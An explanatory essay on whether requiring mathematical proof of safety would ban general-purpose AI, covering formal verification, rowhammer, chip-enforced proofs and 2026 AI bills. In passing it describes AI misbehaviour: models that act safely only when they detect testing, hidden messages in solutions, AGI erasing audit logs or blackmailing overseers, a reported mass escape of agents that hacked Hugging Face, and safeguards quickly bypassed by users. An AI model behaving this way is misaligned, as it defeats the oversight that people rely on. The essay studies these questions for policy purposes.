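# Would a law requiring proof of safety ban general-purpose AI?

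## What does it mean to prove that an AI system is safe?

A proof of safety for an AI system is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check line by line, that the system will stay within limits people wrote down beforehand. Engineers already have such proofs for a few small, critical pieces of software. Some AI researchers want to require them for advanced AI as well, so that without a proof a company could not deploy the system, or chips would not run it. But the best-known AI products are chat assistants that take questions on any subject and agents that carry out whatever job a user gives them on a computer. Could anyone lawfully deploy these products if the law required proof?

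### Specification, world model, verifier

The usual starting point is the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which groups several lines of work that aim at quantitative safety guarantees under the name guaranteed safe AI. These approaches share three parts. A formal specification is a mathematical statement of exactly what a system must or must not do. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, the verifier produces a proof certificate, which is a proof that a small, trusted program can check.

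Newcomers tend to leave out the world model. Without one, a verifier can only compare a system's outputs with its inputs, but people who worry about safety care about whether those outputs lead to someone getting hurt.

An appendix to the paper formalizes this. The AI system is a policy π, a rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The world model *m* takes the present state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number is within a permissible range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide through collective deliberation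 how much risk is acceptable.

### A robot arm, worked through

Suppose a robot arm works beside people in a factory, and the safety rule requires it to move slowly when someone is near. The figures below are invented, but engineers use this kind of reasoning.

The words "slowly" and "near" are too vague to use in a proof, so the engineers write a specification: whenever a person is within 1 metre of the arm's working area, the tip of the arm moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second.

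Their world model contains four claims. The controller, which is the software that drives the arm, reads its distance sensor every hundredth of a second. The sensor is off by at most 5 centimetres. The brakes slow the arm's tip by at least 0.05 metres per second in each hundredth of a second. People move at up to 2 metres per second, in any direction. The model allows every path within that speed limit rather than predicting where a person will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach nondeterminism and suggest using it for human behaviour in general, because an accurate and readable model of a human being is probably infeasible.

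The controller never drives the tip faster than 1 metre per second. Whenever the sensor reads less than 1.5 metres, the controller brakes the tip to 0.25 metres per second or less and keeps it at or below that speed.

The proof works backwards from a moment when a person is within 1 metre. At 2 metres per second, a person covers at most 0.4 metres in a fifth of a second, so throughout the previous fifth of a second the person was within 1.4 metres and the sensor read 1.45 metres or less. Those readings were all below 1.5 metres, so the controller was braking or holding the whole time. Braking from full speed to the limit means losing 0.75 metres per second, which takes 15 steps of 0.05, and a fifth of a second contains 20 steps. The tip is therefore already moving at 0.25 metres per second or less. The rule also holds just after someone switches the arm on, because the arm starts from rest.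 No run of the model breaks the rule, so ψ is 1 in the notation above.

A real certificate would spell out each of these steps in a formal language and leave the checking to a program. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it was very hard. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker for the proof language MetaMath that is 300 lines of Python long and can check arbitrary proofs in standard set theory. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, base much of their case on this difference between finding and checking. If anyone can easily check a proof, it does not matter who found it, so an AI that nobody trusts can write both the code and the proof, provided that it does not write the checker.

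### What the certificate leaves out

The arm could still crush a hand against a bench at 0.2 metres per second, or drop a heavy casting on someone's foot, because the certificate covers only its speed near people. Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, words the verification question as "did I build the system right?" and the validation question as "did I build the right system?" A proof can answer only the verification question.

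The certificate also holds only relative to the world model. If a child on a scooter approaches the arm at 4 metres per second, the argument above fails at its second sentence, although its mathematics is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to include such doubts in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The arm takes 100 steps a second, or 2.88 million in an eight-hour shift. With ε at one in a billion, the guaranteed probability for the shift is about 99.7 per cent. With ε at one in a million, it is under 6 per cent. These are lower bounds, and the true probability may be far higher, but they show how accurate a world model has to be before a proof about a long-running system gives much assurance.

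The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that reaches down to its C code, list the proof's assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. If a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory, the proof no longer applies. The developers advise anyone uneasy about the proof to look hard at these assumptions, which they say are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checking.

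Almost all reasoning about software assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer, the standard example of a hardware assumption that turned out to be false, violates this one. DRAM, the common type of computer memory, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory controller rewrites every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each time a program reads or writes a row, the voltage on that row's control wire fluctuates and makes the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, by Berger and Naseredini, describes how, when a program does this hundreds of thousands of times between two rewrites, a neighbouring capacitor drains past its threshold and a bit flips in a row that the program never touched. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website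 If Anyone Builds It, gives a simplified example in which an engineer could prove from the circuit diagram that no program can alter memory cell 2, and a program could still alter it by repeatedly accessing cells 1 and 3.

In the robot arm, the controller might store its braking distance as 1,500 millimetres. If the binary digit that stands for 1,024 flips, the stored distance becomes 476 millimetres, and the arm runs at full speed until a person is less than half a metre away. The certificate still passes its check, because it covers a controller that stores 1,500.

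Chip makers have had more than a decade to fix the rowhammer fault. The first study, in 2014, found it in 110 of 129 memory modules, according to *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*. Manufacturers then added defences, and Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, broke the version in DDR5, the current generation of desktop memory. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reported that the team flipped bits in all 15 modules it tested, made between 2021 and 2024, and took full control of a machine with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. Graphics processors, which run most AI models, are vulnerable too. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 and 2026 that attack their memory. This matters for any scheme in which the chip itself enforces the proof rule. However, *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* reports no known rowhammer attack outside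 academia.

A proof can account for the fault if the model includes it. Berger and Naseredini model memory in which every access can flip nearby bits with some probability, up to a maximum distance. They prove that a program behaves exactly as if the fault did not exist, provided that its data sit further apart than that distance. The proof holds for any flip probabilities, but it depends on the maximum distance, which engineers have to measure. An attack named Half-Double has already flipped bits beyond the immediate neighbours of the accessed memory.

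So every proof rests on facts that somebody measured and nobody proved. Opponents take this as close to decisive. The If Anyone Builds It page, written by people who think that building superintelligence now would be fatal, rejects the demand for proof as one that reality cannot meet. That seems too strong as an objection to proof in general, because tests rest on the same hardware and the same beliefs about the world, and usually nobody writes those beliefs down. Dalrymple and colleagues make this reply, and to address rowhammer they want proofs that extend to the physics of the memory chip. The example does show that a law cannot simply demand "a proof". It also has to name the world model, or someone who will decide which models are good enough.

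### Sound and complete

A sound checker never approves an unsafe system, and a complete one approves every safe system. Advocates of proof object to testing mainly because it is not sound. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

Verifiers achieve soundness by giving up completeness, as the robot arm shows. If its braking distance is cut from 1.5 metres to 1.3, a person could be at 1.25 metres when braking begins, because the sensor may read 5 centimetres too long. At 2 metres per second, that person crosses the 1-metre line after about 12 of the 15 steps that the brakes need, while the tip is still moving at about 0.4 metres per second. The verifier correctly issues no certificate. But if nobody in this factory in fact ever moves faster than 1.4 metres per second, the brakes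 have time for 17 steps and the arm never breaks its rule, so a safe arm has no certificate.

A safe system may lack a proof of safety because the world model is cautious. The specification can be cautious too. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss safety conditions that are "sufficient (but not necessary)", such as a requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world at all, which would exclude many harmless systems. Or a proof may exist that nobody has found. There is also a limit in principle, because no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has some given property of behaviour, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems from the outset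 so that a proof is possible. This is a good answer for new systems of a suitable kind, but it does not help with a system that somebody has already built another way.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that the lack of a proof is itself a warning. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from them. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is right for a finite machine inside a fixed world model, since a prover could in principle check every state. But a device with one kilobyte of memory has about 10 to the power 2,466 states, far too many to check in practice. A regulator can observe only that nobody has produced a proof, which doesn't show that no proof exists.

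Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of demonstrating safety above some threshold of risk or capability. A proof mandate would then bar any system without a proof, whether it is dangerous, harmless but hard to analyze, or harmless with a proof a year away. Advocates knowingly accept the loss of harmless systems because they fear that approving a dangerous one could be catastrophic. The size of that loss depends on how many useful systems lack a proof.

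### What makes a system general-purpose

An AI system is general-purpose if it takes on tasks that its maker did not list in advance. The *Singapore Consensus* uses a similar definition, covering systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, including agents that plan and act on a computer with little human oversight. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly capable and would act alone, but it would not be general-purpose because it would only drive.

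For a proof, the two systems differ in what the specification and the world model must contain. The arm takes in a distance and a speed, and it can break only one rule. An assistant takes in any text, and whether its answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. The same laboratory protocol can help a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. Dalrymple and colleagues call writing safety specifications routine in automated controller design. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they say, a robust specification would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm in any case. They grade specifications on a scale from none to a complete encoding of what humans want, and an open-ended assistant seems to need one near the upper end.

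### Three senses of "ban"

People who say that requiring proof of safety would ban general-purpose AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean that no general-purpose system can comply, because nobody can write the specification or nobody can prove that a system meets it. This is a "de facto ban" in the strict sense, because the law does not explicitly prohibit general-purpose systems but sets a condition that none of them can satisfy.

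People who call such a law a ban may mean that developers could comply only with products that are no longer general-purpose. A company might, for example, withdraw its assistant and certify a program that answers questions about train times. Some advocates' plans come close to this. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy under their scheme will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code, with a proof, and they expect no loss of performance. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests that some abilities may not survive the rewriting, and classes the technique as a form of capability reduction. It notes that a physicist who discovers an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually program it, but cannot program whatever lets a person recognise their own mother.

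Or they may mean that compliance is possible but so expensive that the law amounts to a ban. Tegmark and Omohundro think provable safety is worth "possibly large amounts of expense", and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, against a world economy that they put at $105 trillion in 2023. Costs on that scale would stop small developers first, and might leave general-purpose AI legal for a handful of companies or governments.

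Whether a proof is impossible or only expensive also depends on how long a company can wait. If nobody can find a proof this year, it is impossible for a company that must release a product this year, but a company that can wait could pay for the work of finding it.

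## Who has proposed requiring proof, and what do laws require now?

The proposal Tegmark and Omohundro published in September 2023 comes closest to a draft law. It amounts to a proof mandate, a rule in law or built into hardware that nobody may run or deploy an AI system without a proof certificate. No legislature has adopted such a rule, and existing laws on advanced AI accept much weaker evidence.

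### A chip that refuses

Tegmark and Omohundro model their rule on drug regulation. In the United States, a company must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine meets certain standards before selling it. Tegmark and Omohundro want the company behind a potentially harmful AI system to carry the same burden, under standards that society agrees on. But enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that its chips run only code with a proof of compliance.

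The scheme is based on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such software comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification, and the chip checks the proof before running the code. Tegmark and Omohundro want similar checks in other machines, such as drones and DNA synthesizers. They call the secure devices that would do the checking "provable contracts". Other provable contracts would control how people change the rules, for example by requiring a fixed voting procedure.

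They illustrate this with an attack scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesize the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. Under the full scheme, the design program would not release a design without a proof that it is safe for humans, and the data centre's chips would not run an uncertified design program. The synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof too, so the group would have to defeat several checks.

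The main argument for a check inside the chip over ordinary licensing is that it also covers models anyone can download. A chip that won't run unproved code restricts everyone who has a copy of the model, not just the company that holds a licence. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, and that its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leaked within a week.

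They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. The specifications would be stricter where the risk is higher. But they don't define "sufficiently powerful" hardware, so it's unclear which chips the rule would cover. The rule would apply to every program that runs on a covered chip, including weather simulations as well as chat assistants, though a simple specification would probably be enough for a weather simulation.

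Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposed rule to the regulation of medicines. The comparison is fair about who bears the burden of proof but misleading about the evidence required, because their rule would be far stricter. The FDA approves drugs based on statistical evidence from clinical trials, and it accepts known side effects when the benefits outweigh them. No drug has a mathematical proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro reject statistical evidence for powerful AI because they think an adversary can easily manufacture it. They also don't expect today's assistants, which are neural networks, to pass in their present form.

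### Contracts instead of lawsuits

A government could instead let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. In the 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro expects this to fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that thinks about as well as people do, because victims can sue only if they know whose system hurt them. An AGI good at hacking could erase the audit records. People can also download an open model and retrain it on a consumer graphics card, and Meta reports more than a billion downloads of its Llama models, so victims may be unable to identify anyone to sue.

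One remedy is to give AI models and their outputs cryptographically signed records of where they came from. Sony already makes cameras that sign each image so that people can detect any alteration. Social networks, cloud providers and drone makers could refuse anything without a signed record. Omohundro thinks this would make liability workable again wherever companies took part, but liability only assigns blame after harm has occurred, and he wants to prevent it.

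Omohundro therefore returns to provable contracts, which he describes as a generalization of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction when their conditions are met. People would write the rules in advance instead of approving each decision, because he thinks humans are too slow to supervise an AGI and it could bribe or blackmail them. Someone would have to translate the rules of physics, engineering, economics and other fields into formal language. He expects AI to do much of this from existing manuals and textbooks, and notes that a formal version is usually four to ten times as long as the original.

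The essay favours software that wraps an untrusted model and checks each action the model proposes before carrying it out. The 2023 paper also allowed for this, alongside chips that run only proved programs. People who call for "proof of safety" do not always say whether they mean a proof for each action or a proof about the model itself. If the law required a proof for each action, a company might keep its present chat model and build a checker around it, but if the law required a proof about the model, the company would have to switch the model off until somebody found one.

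The proposals also differ in how many systems they would cover. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a threshold that would exempt a spam filter, but the leading general-purpose models are the most likely to exceed it.

### An objection from April 2023

Five months before Tegmark and Omohundro published, a post that opened a discussion on an online AI safety forum criticised the habit of presuming a model safe when independent testers find no danger in it. Its author wanted developers to show beyond a reasonable doubt that their models are safe, and a government body to review the evidence, citing the FDA as an example. One possible standard was a nearly complete understanding of how a model makes its decisions. The author admitted the main difficulty, which was that nobody could yet say concretely what evidence would be enough.

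A reader replied that the most obvious reading of this rule was a ban on all AI development. The reader argued that demanding proof makes sense when engineers know that certain designs are safe and the state wants to be sure that companies use them, but nobody knew which AI designs were safe or what a proof would look like. Officials who enforced the rule as written would therefore stop all AI development. If they enforced it loosely, developers might submit a six-thousand-page file that satisfied regulators, and only large companies with compliance departments could afford to write one. Or developers might prove something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur. That would be a hollow proof, a valid proof of a property too weak or narrow to bear on the harm the law is meant to prevent.

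One reader preferred the term "burden of evidence", and expected that in practice a developer would report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model without finding a problem. Another warned that the FDA has sometimes kept good medicines off the market, and would rather copy aviation safety. A third feared that very strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a careless one reach AGI first.

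The reader's argument against the literal reading seems right to me if "proof" means mathematical proof. No developer could have met that requirement in 2023.

But "beyond a reasonable doubt" is a courtroom standard, and juries convict people without mathematical proof. Whether the rule amounts to a ban therefore depends on what evidence the law accepts, which lawmakers have since had to decide.

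### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a formal proof of safety. California's SB 1047, the bill that caused the biggest fight over the burden of proof, did not require one either. An earlier version required developers of the largest models to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators weakened the standard to "reasonable care" before they passed the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

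California then passed SB 53, in force since January 2026. It mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize what it and many other leading developers already did. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) criticize SB 53 for keeping the older bill's claims about catastrophic risk while dropping the means of checking them, including outside safety determinations and a required off switch. They overstate the losses by including civil penalties, since developers who break their published commitments under SB 53 do face fines.

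New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits add an outside check on companies' own claims, but they are not a condition for releasing a model.

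The EU AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. However, the Act does not require providers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

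Even these softer demands can require more than current methods can deliver. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A legislature can work around this by accepting the best available audit, but a chip that checks proofs cannot accept a substitute for a proof.

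### Bills that would stop a model

Several proposals from 2026 would let the state block a model, but they differ on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's is the most lenient to developers. In June the company published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework that calls for independent evaluators and a regulator "with teeth". According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

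In October a draft bill based on it leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how the bill would work. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the bill did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

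This is close to the reverse of a proof mandate, since a model stays on the market unless the government proves that it is dangerous. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the principle. Cimino called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted courts to guard against its abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, answers that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would revise the draft.

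The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, as would most versions of the rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act because it sets standards for evaluators and licenses them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced treats state law much as Anthropic's draft does, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

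The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a stricter draft, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The burden would come before release, as advocates of proof want, but the draft would require tests rather than proof.

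Two other bills would ban superintelligence regardless of what evidence a developer offered. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Barrett (2026) reported its launch on 23 September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders pointed to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

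The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could well apply that definition to the best assistants already on sale, so the bill's text might itself ban general-purpose AI, whereas a proof mandate would do so only in effect.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted Britain's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It still reaches general-purpose models through what it calls precursor skills, which include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and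 developing weapons. If a developer's work materially improves one of these skills, the court presumes a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. A better programming assistant will often be better at hacking too, so ordinary progress could trigger the presumption. The developer could respond that it took the precautions the minister had prescribed, and the minister would have to show Parliament why those precautions give "a reasonable degree of assurance".

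The bill is unlikely to pass because the government opposes it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*) and bills of this kind very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

| Measure | Status | Who bears the burden | What evidence counts | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's plan | Proposal, 2023 | Developer | Machine-checkable proof | Chips refuse to run the system |
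| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Developer | Safety protocol, tests, outside review | Civil penalties |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Its own published framework and reports | Fines |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developer | Published framework, incident reports | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Developer | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Developer breaks the law, but needs no approval to release |
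| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Provider | Evaluations, adversarial tests, documents | Fines, possible limits on market access |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Commerce Department | Its case in court | Model stays on the market |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Draft, December 2026 | Developer | Independent safety tests | No use or deployment |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Unveiled September 2026 | Developer, once the agency exists | Rules still to be written | Pause; no evidence permits superintelligence |
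| UK superintelligence bill | Introduced September 2026 | Prosecutor, with presumptions against the developer | Prescribed precautions | Fines or prison; no evidence permits superintelligence |

### Claims that testing cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu argue in a May 2026 paper that governments already ask for more evidence than developers can provide. The paper covers 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They say many of these call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers' evidence comes mostly from behavioural testing, in which people give a model questions and tasks and record what it does.

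Their central argument concerns a model that has a harmful objective but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Its test record will be identical to that of a harmless model, so clean results give a regulator no reason to think the model is either one. A regulator who put the chance of such a model at 5 per cent before ten thousand clean tests should still put it at 5 per cent afterwards. Testing works much better for showing that a model has some ability or for measuring bias, and Seth and Sankarapu accept it for those purposes.

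To measure the mismatch, they compare the access to a model that each law's evidence implicitly requires with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. Their scale has five levels: seeing only outputs, reading documents, partly inspecting the model's internals, full inspection, and having evaluators embedded with the state. In all seven of their main cases, the available access is insufficient for at least one claim. SB 53 does worst. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, does best because many of its claims break down into things a tester can measure.

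They want evaluators to look inside models with tools such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier reruns such checks in a sealed computing environment, and they hope that by 2028 a European filing could include a machine-readable certificate of the results. The certificate would report how well a probe scored on a set of test cases, so it would not be a proof certificate. A capable adversary could exploit a probe that misses even one deceptive answer in a hundred.

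The word "demands" in Seth and Sankarapu's title is too strong. They checked only four of the 21 texts against the law itself, and they distinguish satisfying a statute from verifying the claim behind it. Companies can comply with SB 53 today by publishing a framework and keeping to it, without establishing that their models have no hidden objectives. If a regulator required general-purpose developers to establish the claim itself, and accepted only evidence able to support it, they would be no more able to comply than under a proof mandate. Seth and Sankarapu recognize this problem and advise governments to ask for narrower claims if the pilot fails.

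## Can a safety specification be written for an open-ended assistant?

If the law required a proof certificate for a chat assistant, developers would first need a formal specification of safe conversation, and nobody has one. Whether the law would amount to a ban depends largely on whether anyone could write one.

### From no specification to everything people want

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications on an eight-level scale, from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete encoding of what humans want). A higher level justifies more confidence in the guarantee but is harder to reach. Two of the colleagues, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, discussed the paper's scales in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

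A specification has to be mathematical, so level 0, plain-English guidelines and a team of people who rate answers cannot support a guarantee. But a guarantee does not need level 7. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the programme will often specify only which states of the world are off limits in a particular setting, which is a smaller job than writing down all human preferences.

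Suppose a company worries that its assistant will lead somebody to take too much of a painkiller. It could pay people to mark answers as safe or unsafe, collect a few thousand test questions with acceptable answers, or write a principle in English, but none of these is a formal specification. A formula that forbids any answer from recommending more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day is a formal specification, but it restricts only what the assistant recommends. To limit overdoses themselves, the company could build a mathematical model of readers and their bodies, and formally require that the chance of an overdose in that model stay below one in a million.

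### Trying to formalise "never give harmful advice"

The simplest specification treats harm as a property of text. Let H be the set of all question-answer pairs in which the answer is harmful, and require that the assistant never produce a pair in H. This requirement is exact, but H is hard to define. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and the assistant answers 4 grams. That is standard advice for most adults, but it could be dangerous for someone who has a damaged liver or is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. The same question and answer can be harmful for one user and safe for another, so no set of question-answer pairs can serve as H.

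Harm has to be a relation between an answer, a person and a situation, so the specification needs a world model. A better attempt compares each answer with silence, because some people come to harm whatever the assistant does. For every person *u* who might be asking, it requires

P(harm to *u* after answer *a*) − P(harm to *u* after no answer) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number that society has agreed to tolerate.

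To evaluate this, the world model needs facts that the assistant cannot see, such as the state of the user's liver, what is in the bathroom cabinet, and whether the user will follow the advice, misread it or pass it on to a child. The robot arm's world model allowed for every path that a person might walk. If an assistant's model similarly allows for every possible reader and reaction, some reader will come to harm after almost any sentence. For example, if an assistant tells people with headaches to rest and drink water, one of them may have meningitis and stay at home. If δ is small enough to be meaningful, no useful answer passes. The arm did not have this problem because walking speed has a limit, but nobody knows a comparable limit on what people may do after reading a paragraph.

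A reader of Ammann's defence asked how anyone could build such a cautious model of human psychology. Another reader suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can harm a person's mind, and letting the AI send less than that. The idea draws on Ammann's answer to a different worry, that an AI might hide something in a solution that passes its checks. If a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only hand it over or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring a unique solution is too demanding, Ammann would limit the AI's freedom to choose among solutions.

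Limiting the information in each reply could work for a mathematical problem with one right answer. But a request for advice has no single correct reply, and nobody knows how many bits of information are safe. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word reply conveys about a thousand bits.

Even with a perfect model of every reader, the specification would need a definition of harm. If a patient with terminal cancer asks whether to stop chemotherapy, or a healthy adult asks how to fast for ten days, doctors may disagree about whether encouragement would be harmful, but a formula has to return true or false. Tan's framework for safety-critical engineering, in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), allows for requirements that no program can compute and requirements on which competent experts may legitimately disagree. Tan treats an organisation's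 approval of a formal version of a requirement as a recorded decision, not as proof that the formula captures what people meant.

A regulator could settle disputed cases by decree, as governments do when they set speed limits, but it would need a ruling for every disputed question on every subject. A speed limit fixes one number for one activity, while people ask assistants about medicine, money, marriage and anything else.

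Developers could try to avoid defining harm by training a classifier, a second model that gives each answer a harm score, and requiring every score to stay below a threshold. This rule is formal because the classifier is a mathematical function, but it limits the score rather than the harm, and the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it misses one harmful answer in a thousand. If a user tries a thousand differently worded requests, and each produces a harmful answer with the same independent chance of being missed, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 5,000 attempts it is over 99 per cent. Training can also produce harmful answers that the classifier misses, even without a malicious user, because a process that rewards low scores will also reward answers that the classifier misjudges. In both cases, a proof that every score stayed below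 the threshold would still be valid even though harmful answers had got through.

Another option is to regulate sincerity instead of harm, by requiring that the assistant never tell a user something is safe while believing it is dangerous. Stating this rule formally requires a function that takes the network's internal numbers and returns what the model believes. Seth and Sankarapu's probes are meant to read such beliefs, but they have the same weakness under pressure. And a model that was sincerely mistaken about a drug would obey the rule while hurting people.

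### What advocates concede about chatbots

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that nobody should expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform people. In a reply, Ammann disputes much of the essay but agrees on this point. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety formally "seems intractable".

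Ammann thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their differences average out in a large group. To cover more domains, Ammann would use the same workflow to produce many narrow systems, each with its own world model and specification. A company could then have one certified system for its warehouse and another for its power supply. Together these systems might do a great deal of useful work, but none of them would be an open-ended assistant.

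The programme is also meant for AI so capable that people may no longer be able to talk to it safely, because it could model and exploit human psychology. The aim is to contain such a system and still get useful results from it, so the plan would replace open conversation with a narrower channel for the most capable models.

Omohundro went further in the comments under Ammann's post, arguing that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem humans want solved just as well. That is plausible for circuit design, but it seems wrong for much of what people ask of assistants. Someone who wants help with a letter to an estranged brother, for example, could not state formally what would count as a solution. Another commenter asked advocates to estimate what share of economically valuable work fits the formal pattern. The larger that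 share, the less society would lose under a proof mandate.

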